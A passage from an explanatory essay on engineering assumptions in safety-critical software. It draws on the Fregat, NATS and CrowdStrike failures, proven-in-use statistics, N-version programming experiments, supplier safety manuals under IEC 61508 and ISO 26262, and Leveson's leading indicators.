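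Fregat's engineers had relied on an algorithm that was supposed to turn the stage to the right orientation on any mission. Long experience supported that assumption. Glavkosmos' *ROSCOSMOS. SOYUZ-2.1b FAILURE INVESTIGATION COMMISSION OUTPUTS* (2017), an official summary of the Russian investigation, counts 61 Fregat missions from three other launch sites and more than 200 spacecraft delivered.

The launch from Vostochny used a new combination of launch table settings and flight directions for the rocket and its upper stage. Spaceflight101's *Previously Undetected Software Bug Potential Cause for Soyuz/Fregat Failure* reports that the rocket had to roll 174 degrees after lift-off before heading almost due north. According to Seradata's *Soyuz 2-1B Fregat software design fault caused launch failure says Roscosmos* (2017), the designers had not realised how the extra rotation would affect Fregat.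 Fregat's control system then miscalculated the stage's orientation, as a Roscosmos official explains in Interfax's *Nov 28 accident after launch from Vostochny*.

The commission's findings don't support the explanation that somebody had loaded the settings for another launch site. Experts had cleared the trajectory, and it had passed the usual ground tests. The new site made the dangerous combination possible, but the commission thought that the same rocket with the same satellites might have succeeded from Vostochny in summer, or if planners had chosen other zones for the spent stages to fall in.

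The commission found no errors in the flight software, while the Roscosmos official blamed flaws in the control system's software algorithms. Both statements can be true if the program implemented the algorithms correctly but the algorithms were wrong for this combination. Checking the program against the algorithms would then have found no errors. Roscosmos promised to correct the algorithms and develop new procedures for simulating flights.

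### Two waypoints called DVL, 2023

On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, the British air traffic control company NATS lost its automatic processing of flight plans. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed an independent panel to investigate, and the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes the sequence of events in detail.

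For each flight, airlines file a plan that lists *waypoints*, named points along the route. Eurocontrol, which manages the European network, adds more waypoints and passes the plan on. Software at NATS then extracts the part of the route over the United Kingdom. Its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, built it to accept a waypoint as the exit from British airspace only if the name also appeared in the airline's original plan. This works as long as a name refers to the same place in both lists.

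The plan that caused the trouble was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris:

1. The software found the point where the flight would enter British airspace.
2. It looked for the exit and found two candidates in turn. Eurocontrol had added both, so neither was in the airline's plan and the software rejected them.
3. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The airline's plan did contain DVL, so the software accepted it.
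4. The DVL in the airline's plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the flight would pass long before it reached Britain. The British part of the route now ended before it began.
5. The software raised a critical exception and disconnected itself, to avoid sending false data to controllers.
6. The backup, with the same software on separate equipment, took over, received the same plan and did the same.

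All this took about 20 seconds. As on Ariane 5's Flight 501, both units followed a rule to stop when they met an exception.

According to NATS, the assumption had held for more than 15 million flight plans since September 2018. The industry knew that some waypoints around the world share names, but international naming standards limit the confusion. NATS lists six conditions that had to coincide, including that a waypoint named DVL lay on each side of British airspace and that the real exit point was missing from the airline's plan. The route from Los Angeles varied from day to day and had never before met all six conditions.

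In June 2024 NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software and found that it would have detected that the result was nonsense, passed the plan to staff and carried on with the others. NATS had not known that this check existed. Frequentis Comsoft had largely rewritten the software in 2021, for a change to the airspace controlled from Prestwick in Scotland, and the new version lacked the check. The Therac-25 had similarly lost a protection that its programmers had not known they relied on.

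With both systems down, staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 or so in a busy period, so NATS had to restrict flights. The faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue, so each time engineers reconnected the software, it received the plan again and stopped. They called in Frequentis Comsoft only after four hours, and by its own estimate the company found the solution within 30 minutes. The panel found no safety incidents, but the failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

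NATS defended the shutdown by saying that the software could not determine whether one flight plan or many were at fault. The panel thought the design should have set the bad plan aside. The panel's argument is stronger, because the 2018 version of the software would have done almost exactly that.

### A twenty-first field, 2024

CrowdStrike, a security company, sells a program called a *sensor* that watches computers for signs of attack, and regularly sends it new data describing what to look for. On 19 July 2024 one of these updates crashed Windows computers, millions of them according to This Week Health's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages*.

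In February CrowdStrike had added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. Its definition had 21 fields, and the company's engineers assumed the sensor would supply a value for each, but the sensor's code supplied only 20, SC Media UK reports.

The assumption was false from the start, but for months it did no harm. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* explains that the tests and the first updates had a *wildcard* in the twenty-first field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor did not need to look up the missing value. The updates CrowdStrike sent out between 8 and 24 April all worked, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub*.

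The July update was the first to put a specific criterion in that field. CrowdStrike's validation program accepted the update because the program also allowed for 21 fields. The sensors then tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20, which took them past the end of the list and crashed the computers. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crashes to the mismatch, the sensor's failure to check the length of the list, and the lack of a test with a non-wildcard value in the last field. The July update changed only data, and the fault was already in the sensor's code.

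CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of the sensors were back online by 29 July. The company has since added two checks, either of which would have prevented the crash. It now checks the number of fields when it builds the sensor, and the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it, according to The Hacker News' *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024).

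### Which failures a written limit could have caught

| Kind of assumption | Case | What people took for granted | Could a written limit have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | Patriot | A battery runs for a few hours at one site | Yes, as a number of hours |
| Units | Mars Climate Orbiter | The file is in newton-seconds | No, the specification already gave the unit |
| Likeness to an earlier model | Mars Climate Orbiter | Thrusters fire about as often as on Surveyor | Probably, as a list of differences |
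| Launch site and direction | Soyuz-Fregat | The algorithm works for any combination | Perhaps, as a list of combinations tested |
| Unique names | British flight plans | The same name means the same place | No, the supplier had a description of the problem |
| Message format | CrowdStrike | The sensor supplies a value for every field | Yes, if a program compares the numbers |

The Patriot is the clearest case for writing a limit down. By 11 February the Army had enough data to issue an instruction such as "restart at least every 20 hours", or every eight hours to be safe. The message of 21 February went to the right people and addressed the right problem, but it gave no limit in hours.

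CrowdStrike's limit was also a single number, but putting it in a manual probably wouldn't have helped much. The people who wrote the updates worked from a definition with 21 fields, and their validation program used the same number. They needed an automatic check that compared this number with the number of inputs the sensor supplied.

The Mars Climate Orbiter's specification gave the unit for the thruster figures, but the programmers did not follow it. NASA's investigators found that nobody appeared to have tested the ground software from end to end. Such a test could have compared the software's output with the specification. With a short list of differences from Surveyor, including the solar panel, the navigators could also have known to expect more firings and to take errors in the thruster figures more seriously.

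Nobody could have written down the limit of Fregat's algorithm, because nobody knew it. The engineers could have listed the combinations of launch settings they had tested or flown, and the one for Vostochny would not have been on the list. But new missions often differ a little from old ones, so somebody would still have had to judge which differences required a new simulation.

Frequentis Comsoft had a guide from NATS on handling duplicate waypoints. NATS had not turned every step of the guide into a formal requirement, and the supplier's programmers missed the step on duplicates. Stricter requirements and a test for each might have caught the omission. Software that set aside any plan it could not process would have kept running even if nobody had thought of duplicate names.

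## Why service records, tests and backup units did not reveal the assumption

Fregat, the British flight-plan software and Ariane 5's guidance units all had long service records. The guidance units had also passed their tests, and one served as a backup for the other. The engineers had reason to trust this evidence, but it all came from conditions in which the false assumption did no harm.

### How much a clean record proves

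A *proven in use* argument infers that a component is reliable from a long service record without failure. Suppose the component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. It then runs for t hours without failing with probability e^(−λt). An engineer wants to claim that λ is below some limit r. If the true rate were r or higher, the component would get through t hours with a probability of at most e^(−rt). Once that probability has shrunk to 1 − C, she can make her claim with confidence C. This takes

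t = −ln(1 − C) / r

hours without a failure. For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 hours needs about 30,000 hours. If the component fails once along the way, the 3 becomes about 4.7.

| Claim: fewer than one failure in | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Years for a single unit running non-stop | Who needs such a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
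| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 | – |
| 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 | Lowest grade of IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics |
| 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 | Second-highest grade of EN 50129, for railway signalling |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 | Airliners, for catastrophic failures |

The Therac-25's record before the first accident fell well short of the second row.

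Standards don't always follow this arithmetic. For its two highest grades, EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment, along with a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes. Schäbe and Braband point out that the standard doesn't explain these figures. By the formula, a million failure-free hours supports a claim of about three failures in a million hours, which is 30 times the rate allowed for the lower of the two grades, so the record can only supplement the analysis.

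### A class of input that never came up

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which is its weak point. A design error has no failure rate of its own, so how often software fails depends on how people use it. Engineers describe this use with an *operational profile*, the range of inputs and conditions the software meets and how often each occurs. *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) recounts that John Musa, who pioneered the idea, listed a program's "run types" with the probability of each.

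Suppose engineers divide the inputs into classes. Class i makes up a share qᵢ of all demands on the component, and the component fails on a fraction fᵢ of them. The overall probability of failure is

P = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + … + qₙfₙ.

The f values depend on the component and the q values on its surroundings, so two people can run identical software and face different risks. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) extends this point from older software to AI models.

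Here is an invented component with three classes of input:

| Class | Fraction that fails | Share in the old use | Share in the new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 89% |
| B | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| C | 1 | 0% | 1% |

In the old use, P = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. After a million demands without a failure, the formula, with demands in place of hours, gives 95 per cent confidence that the component fails fewer than three times in a million demands. In the new use P is 0.01, over 3,000 times that limit. Even a billion demands in the old use would have produced no failures. But if testers had drawn just 300 demands at random from the new use, they would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

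The total number of demands does not reveal the gap. If the engineers had counted demands by class, they would have found 900,000 for A, 100,000 for B and none for C, and could have asked whether C would ever occur. But they could have counted C only if somebody had thought of it as a class. On Ariane, class C was a horizontal bias above 32,767, which nobody had listed among the conditions to compare.

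IEC 61508 accepts a proven-in-use argument only if the earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones or close enough. Its statistical annex also requires that the demands had the same distribution as in the new use, that the runs were independent, and that there was an adequate way to detect failures. The Therac-20 would not have met the last condition, because people regarded its blown fuses as a nuisance.

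It is hard to judge whether two uses are "sufficiently close". Any two uses differ in countless ways, and an engineer can compare them only on the points she thinks matter. Ariane 5's early trajectory differed from Ariane 4's, but only someone who knew that a number in the software depended on the trajectory would have seen the danger. An engineer therefore needs a list of the component's boundary assumptions before she can apply the rule properly.

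### Why testing cannot fill the gap

Testers can try to reproduce the new use. In *statistical testing*, they generate inputs at random. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that each kind of input must come up as often as it will in real operation. Otherwise, the estimated failure rate will not apply to the software's real use.

Testers in the accidents described so far left out the dangerous class of input altogether. The Ariane engineers simulated the guidance units, Boeing's simulator pilots never saw a failed vane, and CrowdStrike's testers always put a wildcard in the last field. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes a partial remedy in which engineers update the profile whenever the environment changes, work out which classes of input are most sensitive to the change, and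 run additional tests on those. This would help where a known class becomes more common, as happened with long running times for the Patriot, but not where a class was never listed.

For the strictest safety targets, testers would run out of time even with a perfect profile. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, showed in 1993 that n hours without a failure give only an even chance of another n. Suppose an assessor knows nothing else about the system and treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand. After n clean hours, the probability of m more is

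n / (n + m),

which is one half when m equals n.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that catastrophic failures in airliners must be so rare that none is expected in the whole life of all aircraft of a type, which means a rate of about one in a billion hours. Testing for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Demonstrating this rate with 95 per cent confidence would take three times as long. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, also concluded at NASA that no statistical method can establish reliability at this level, whether or not the software includes backup versions.

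Bloomfield and Rushby think that even a modest target, such as one failure in a thousand demands, is harder to test for than it looks. The test equipment must reproduce the real environment, the operational profile must be accurate, and testers must be able to judge each result correctly. Using the system "randomly" is not the same as sampling from its operational profile.

Airliners nevertheless have an excellent safety record, because regulators don't rely on tests alone. Engineers also examine how an aircraft's designers developed it, which gives them reasons to think it has few faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if an assessor is already 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. A new type flies little in its first year, so confidence in 100,000 hours might be enough, and 10,000 hours of testing can provide it. The first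 year's flying then supports confidence in the second, and so on. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to this step-by-step argument when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when engineers have good prior reasons for confidence.

The argument depends mostly on that prior 95 per cent, which has to cover the assumptions about the environment as well as the code. An assessor of MCAS could have become confident without good reason after finding that Boeing's analysis matched the FAA's guidance on pilots. Each further step also depends on the future resembling the past. Bloomfield and Rushby list changes in the environment among the things such an argument must deal with separately.

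### Errors that start in the requirements

Checking a program against its requirements is a poor way to find a requirement that is wrong or missing. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) investigated how often dangerous errors begin with such requirements. It classified the errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of Voyager and Galileo, two NASA missions to the outer planets. Of these errors, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo had potentially significant or catastrophic effects.

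In about 45 of the Voyager errors (52 per cent) and 57 of the Galileo errors (47 per cent), the software had the right function but carried it out wrongly. The others fell into three groups. In the first, the programmers had left out an operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable. In the second, they had used a wrong value for a limit or condition, and 73 per cent of all errors of this type were safety-related. The third group was faults at the interfaces with other parts of the spacecraft.

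Lutz then looked at why people had made these errors. The interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between the developers and other teams, often the systems engineers, rather than within a team. The rest arose mainly because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors with this cause, the requirement was missing. Her advice included input checks, overflow protection and limits on signals that grow too large. Ariane 5 flew three years later without one such limit.

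Other counts are more mixed. An engineer writing in NASA's *ASK* magazine (2013) reports that most of the 130 root causes his team examined came from a poor understanding of a function or an interface, not from coding. But in slides published by NASA (2016), the three dominant types of problem were coding faults, requirement faults and data problems, which together accounted for 82 to 86 per cent of the change requests in each release. Coding, interface and integration faults were about as common as requirements and design faults, or more common. The slides seem to cover changes in general, while Lutz's claim concerns the dangerous ones, so both may be right. She found that errors without safety consequences came more often from design.

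Testers caught all the errors in Lutz's study before launch, so her figures leave out the errors that testing misses. *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, a later paper by Lutz and Mikulski, covers seven spacecraft whose engineers changed the software's requirements after something went wrong in flight.

Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* examines 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine in ten of them in aerospace, in which software behaved unexpectedly after testing had missed the problem. In 40 per cent, more code would have averted the failure, usually code for a situation that the designers had not anticipated. Ten of the 55 were programming errors in the traditional sense, and none came from a compiler, an operating system or the choice of programming language. Prokop questions whether testing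 existing code can reveal missing code, and recommends testing with the real hardware and feeding in abnormal and random inputs.

Prokop admits that her categories are subjective. She counts nine incidents, including the 737 MAX, as "unknown-unknowns", which the engineers could not reasonably have foreseen. That seems generous, since MCAS relied on a single vane by design and Boeing had written down what it expected of pilots. She also classes Ariane 5 as a programming error, which Le Lann would have disputed. Her collection contains only incidents that left good records, so the percentages are a rough guide to what escapes testing but don't measure how often software fails.

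### Backup units that fail together

Backup units protect well against parts that wear out, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this protection does not extend directly to software design faults. Prokop thinks many or even all of the 55 incidents she studied could count as common-cause failures, because every copy of a program contains the same error.

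Most backup arrangements also take over only when a unit stops producing output. In 85 per cent of the incidents Prokop studied, the software kept running and produced wrong output, which is harder for another machine to detect.

One response is *N-version programming*, which researchers proposed in 1978. Several teams write the same program separately from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. If three versions each fail independently with a small probability p, the majority is wrong with a probability of only about 3p².

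Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The problem came from an aerospace company, and an earlier experiment had already exposed the ambiguities in its specification. The students worked alone and could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The experimenters used a different set of tests for each program so that they would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

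Knight and Leveson ran 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine, on a million random inputs. They compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a real system would take about 20 years to encounter that many unusual events.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, given their individual failure rates. This happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. The z statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

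Some pairs of programs failed on many of the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million inputs. An Irvine program failed on only 936, including all 323 of those.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program had to use. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Neither mistake came from the specification. Students who had never met made the same false assumptions because they were easy to make.

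Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. They argued that it had tested a casual classroom process instead of the real method, with too little testing and too small a problem. In their own UCLA experiment, the 82 faults that programmers removed before acceptance had included only one identical pair.

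In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had checked whether the programs in the UCLA experiment failed independently. Counting identical faults does not show this, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ, while Knight and Leveson's had said only what the program should do. They also pointed to a NASA experiment with programs from four universities, where a team that included Kelly also rejected independence.

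| | Knight and Leveson | NASA | Kelly at UCLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 20 | 18 |
| Test inputs | 1,000,000 | 921,000 | 100 |
| Average failure rate, one program | 0.0007 | 0.006 | 0.27 |
| Average failure rate, three programs voting | 0.00004 | 0.0002 | 0.20 |
| Did the programs fail independently? | No | No | Not tested |

Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs on purpose, so his rates aren't comparable with the others. Knight and Leveson make the stronger case on the central question because they measured independence and their critics did not. The critics were right that having students write a program of a few hundred lines is very different from developing aircraft software, but Knight and Leveson had themselves said that the result might not extend to other programs.

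In the experiment, three programs voting failed about 17 times less often than one, so extra versions did help. But if failures had been independent, an average trio would have failed on only about one input in a million, based on the published failure counts. The actual rate was 40 in a million, so a safety case that assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

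An engineer also could not check by testing that the backup programs in her own system fail independently. Suppose two programs each fail on one demand in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail together on one demand in 100 million. Confirming that rate takes about 300 million demands without a joint failure, as many as for a single program with the same failure rate. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify independence at the level that life-critical systems need, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to assume it.

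Knight and Leveson gave all their students a carefully corrected specification, but in several of the accidents the false assumption was in the specification or in what everybody on the project believed. Separate teams would have inherited it. Another team writing Ariane 5's guidance software might have stored the horizontal bias in a larger integer, but it would still have lacked the trajectory data and followed the rule to shut down after any exception. Prokop recommends that engineers who want a truly different backup start from different requirements and keep the testing separate. The question of whether to write several versions has become practical again because language models make them easy to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, though different models can make the same mistakes.

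Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, surveyed research, standards and past airliner programmes for the British defence laboratory Dstl and found no preferred protection against such failures. Some designers use a second program only to detect trouble. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the flaps and slats, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed by more than a set amount, leaving the crew to land by backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. This kind of design misses errors that both programs make, but it doesn't have to work out which program is right. It also needs a safe state to fall back on, such as a stopped train, and Ariane 5 had none 37 seconds into its flight.

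## Safety manuals: how suppliers state the conditions of safe use

Integrators can rarely list a component's boundary assumptions, because many of them come from design decisions they never see. Safety standards for industrial plants and road vehicles therefore require the supplier to list them in a safety manual, which resembles the declaration of limitations that the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board asked for.

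### Compliant items under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 deals with *safety functions*, such as keeping a chemical tank from overflowing. A sensor measures the level, a small computer compares it with a limit, and a valve shuts off the inflow. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and a function with a higher grade must fail less often. A *compliant item* is a part of such a function whose supplier claims that it meets the standard's requirements. It can be a program, a sensor or, as in BSI's *Industrial valves. Functional safety of safety-related automated valves*, a valve or the actuator that moves it.

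Neither the supplier nor the integrator can judge the whole function alone. *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), a guide from the 61508 Association, an industry group, explains that the supplier knows how the part can fail but has no direct knowledge of the rest of the system, the process around it, or how the plant will test and maintain it. The integrator knows those things but usually not the part's design. Knowledge was split in the same way on Ariane 5, where one side knew the unit's limit and the other knew the rocket's trajectory.

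The guide contains a checklist of 22 items for the manual. These are the main ones, with what each means for the integrator:

| Entry in the manual | What the integrator does with it |
|---|---|
| Safety functions, with any limits on timing | Checks that they match what her system needs |
| Ways the part can fail, and how often | Decides which failures are dangerous in her system |
| Diagnostic tests, including any that other equipment must run | Builds in the tests that the part does not run itself |
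| Permitted configurations and the grade each can reach | Uses one of them, and works out the grade again |
| Restrictions, such as temperature or functions unsuitable for safety | Shows that her installation stays within them |
| Maintenance, test intervals and service life | Puts them in the plant's maintenance plan |
| How to report failures to the supplier | Makes sure that somebody does |

Programs do not wear out, so a software manual instead describes the interfaces, the computer the program needs, and the safe state to which it returns after certain failures. The manual also has to list the assumptions the program's developers made, because they could not design for every possible use. The supplier must have evidence for its claims and make the information available to anyone who might build the part into a safety function.

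The conditions in a manual can matter as much as the part itself. Suppose the tank's valve sticks open about once in a million hours, and nobody notices until a technician tests it. If the technician does this every T hours, a fault goes unnoticed for half that time on average. The probability that the valve is stuck when the tank needs it is then roughly

λT / 2,

where λ is the rate of sticking. With a test every year (8,760 hours) the result is 0.0044, and with a test every three years it is 0.013. For a function that acts only on demand, SIL 2 requires a probability below 0.01. If nothing else in the function could fail, the same valve would give the plant SIL 2 with yearly tests and only SIL 1 with a test every three years.

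A good service record can't replace the manual. According to the 61508 Association's *The 61508 Project Engineers Hymn sheet* (2023), only the end user, not a supplier's salesperson, can claim that a part is proven in use, because only the end user has failure records from the same application.

### A part designed for an assumed car

Makers of chips and basic software sell the same product to many car companies, often before they know which cars it will go into. ISO 26262 allows for this with the *safety element out of context*. The supplier assumes a vehicle and a use for the part, and derives safety requirements from them. It develops and checks the part against these requirements, to an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL A to D, with D the strictest). The supplier lists the assumed requirements in the safety manual, along with the *assumptions of use*, the conditions that the integrator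 must meet.

ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guide from the German electronics industry, gives an example of how such a condition arises. A program locks a car's steering column, and must do so only when the car is stationary. It receives the speed from another control unit over the car's internal network. The engineers go through the program piece by piece and ask what would happen if each output were wrong. If the speed reads zero while the car is moving, the steering locks.

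The steering program's designers have it accept a speed of zero only if the message passes a counter and checksum check, and they require the sender to supply the speed signal at ASIL D. Both measures are necessary because a checksum can detect that a message was corrupted in transit, but not that the speed was already wrong when the other unit sent it. The designers cannot meet the second condition themselves, so they have to pass it on. If a supplier sold this program as a safety element out of context, that condition would become an assumption of use.

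The integrator then has work of her own:

1. She derives safety requirements from her own vehicle and checks that the supplier's assumed requirements match them.
2. She makes sure that every assumption of use holds in her vehicle.
3. If a requirement or an assumption doesn't fit, she adds safety measures or chooses another part.
4. She finds other ways to meet any requirements that the part does not cover.
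5. She follows the manual's instructions and justifies every departure from them.

In Michael Jackson's scheme, the supplier shows that the specification S and assumed domain knowledge K together imply an assumed requirement R. The integrator has to show that K is true of her car and that R is what the car needs. The Eclipse Foundation's *Safety Management Guideline*, written for an open-source software platform for cars, divides the work the same way. It also states that proven-in-use arguments generally do not apply to a platform that many companies will build into different vehicles.

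A part designed for many cars usually contains functions that a particular car does not need. ISO 26262 allows them if the integrator can ensure they stay switched off. ZVEI points out that an integrator who removes the code is left with a special version, without the experience other projects have gained with the standard one. The Ariane 5 project had the same reason to leave the alignment function in, but did not switch it off after lift-off.

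### Published conditions and the checks they demand

The American chip maker Microchip publishes a safety manual for devices that it sells as safety elements out of context. In it, Microchip tells integrators to fulfil all the assumptions of use, meet further hardware and software requirements, and run the diagnostic tests they have selected. Microchip's engineers assumed that integrators would meet all of these conditions when they calculated the failure rates in the accompanying table.

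An integrator who cannot meet a condition can show that another measure works about as well, or that the condition is irrelevant to her product, for instance because it concerns a part of the chip she does not use. If she can show neither, she has to estimate how much the failure rate goes up. If she does none of these, Microchip's table is not valid for her product.

The difference can be large. Take an invented chip with 100 dangerous failures in a billion hours, and a diagnostic test that catches 99 per cent of them. The rate of undetected failures is

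100 × (1 − 0.99) = 1 in a billion hours.

An integrator who leaves out the test is back at 100, ten times the usual target for a complete function at ASIL D.

This third option works only for random failures, since a design error has no failure rate to adjust. An integrator who breaks a condition on a program's inputs has to restore the condition, protect the system in some other way or prove that the condition doesn't matter.

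An assumption of use also has to be specific enough to check. AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardises the software architecture of cars, gives the assumptions of use in its *Explanation of Safety Overview* (2025) as "automotive grade electronic control units" from areas such as automated driving, gateways and infotainment, and adds that the list is not complete. An integrator can check that her unit is automotive grade. But no car project could find from the list that its use was unsuitable, because AUTOSAR does not limit its platforms to the areas it names. AUTOSAR publishes an architecture rather than a finished product, and it openly warns that engineers can still build unsafe systems with its safety mechanisms.

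Better examples come from aviation. TCAS is a system in airliners that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Nancy Leveson wrote down the assumptions behind its design while she was taking part in its certification. She gives some of them in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015):

| Limit or feature of TCAS | What has to be true | Possible check |
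|---|---|---|
| It "provides no protection against aircraft without transponders" (devices that answer radar signals) | Such aircraft stay out of the airspace concerned | Search radar records for them |
| It gives no instruction if pilots switch it on in the middle of a conflict | Pilots switch it on before take-off | Audit what crews do |
| Pilots can turn off the instructions to climb or descend | They do so only during take-off or the final approach to parallel runways | Look at flight recorder data |
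| A self-test in flight can disable it for up to 20 seconds | Pilots rarely run the test in flight | Count the tests |

Leveson suggests the audits in the second row, and the other checks are illustrations. Each limit leads to a statement about people or traffic that someone could show to be false.

### Components whose suppliers give no such account

Engineers also use software that comes without a list of assumptions. IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, calls it *software of unknown provenance*. The term covers programs not developed for medical devices, such as an ordinary operating system, and programs without adequate development records. The device manufacturer must specify what it needs from the program and what the program needs to run. If a failure of the program could contribute to harming a patient, the manufacturer must also review the supplier's published list of known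 bugs.

In aviation, DO-178C has rules for *previously developed software*. A company that moves a program to another aircraft has to analyse the change and repeat the checks it affects. If the program's new role is more critical than its old one, the company also has to supply the evidence that the stricter level requires.

The aviation rules build on the evidence from an earlier approval, while a medical manufacturer may have only the program and its documentation. The integrator doesn't get a list of the original developers' assumptions in either case. A list of known bugs would not have helped the Ariane 5 team, because the limit of 32,767 was not a bug on Ariane 4.

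### Watching assumptions in service

A condition that holds when the integrator checks it can become false later, as happened with TCAS. Its designers had decided that pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with an air traffic controller's instructions. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, and Leveson lists three assumptions that failed. Two controllers should have been on duty, but the Swiss control centre had been breaking this rule at night for some time. The pilots should have followed TCAS. Their airline should have trained them to do so, but had not for a long time, and apparently nobody was checking that it did. Any of these failures would have been a warning if somebody had been looking for it.

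Leveson proposes that engineers use a system's assumptions to build *leading indicators*, warning signs that appear before an accident. She distinguishes assumptions that were wrong from the start, assumptions that fail because people do not build or operate the system as its designers expected, and assumptions that later changes make false. For each indicator, engineers record the assumption, how and when somebody will check it, and what to do if it is false. For the Patriot battery at Dhahran, one entry would have been enough, an instruction to check the running time every few hours and restart the battery if it had run for longer than its designers assumed.

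She wants engineers to write the action down in advance because people find reasons to ignore bad news. She also asks whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, not how likely it is to fail, because people are poor at estimating such probabilities and companies often dismiss hazards on the basis of a low estimate.

Leveson answers the objection that a complex system rests on too many assumptions to check by pointing to NASA's Space Shuttle programme. NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on the Shuttle just before it lost Columbia in 2003, and none helped to predict the loss. When she and her colleagues analysed the safety organisation that NASA planned after the accident, they found 250 risks, most of which did not need constant checking. Ioannis Dokas and colleagues tried a related method at a drinking-water plant and identified 43 warning signs, 37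 of them new to the staff, who added 14 to their safety system. The trial shows that the method finds signs that experienced staff consider useful, but not that it prevents accidents. Leveson calls her own experience with TCAS anecdotal.

UL 4600, the standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous machines, requires monitoring. UL's *Intent and key principles* calls the standard's approach claim-based, meaning that the developer writes a safety case on prescribed topics. Some claims have a *safety performance indicator*, a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer must respond.

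*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how these indicators work and where they can fail. Lagging indicators count events such as collisions, and leading indicators count earlier signs, such as a safety mechanism activating unexpectedly. The safety standard UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. Depending on the risk, the developer can slow the vehicles, restrict where they drive or ground the fleet while it corrects the software or the safety case.

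A claim is false if its indicator is violated, but it can be false even while the indicator stays within its threshold. Safety cases are also too large for every claim to have an indicator. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose additional indicators to check the others. One of them detects losses that occurred without a warning from any lower-level indicator, so the developer learns only after a loss that the set was inadequate.

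Monitoring works best for conditions that the system meets every day, such as running time or staffing. Boeing's assumption about pilots concerned their response to a rare failure. Even a careful monitoring programme would have had almost nothing to measure before the flight that preceded Lion Air 610, when a crew first had to deal with MCAS and a false sensor reading together. To test assumptions like that, engineers need simulator sessions that reproduce the whole failure.

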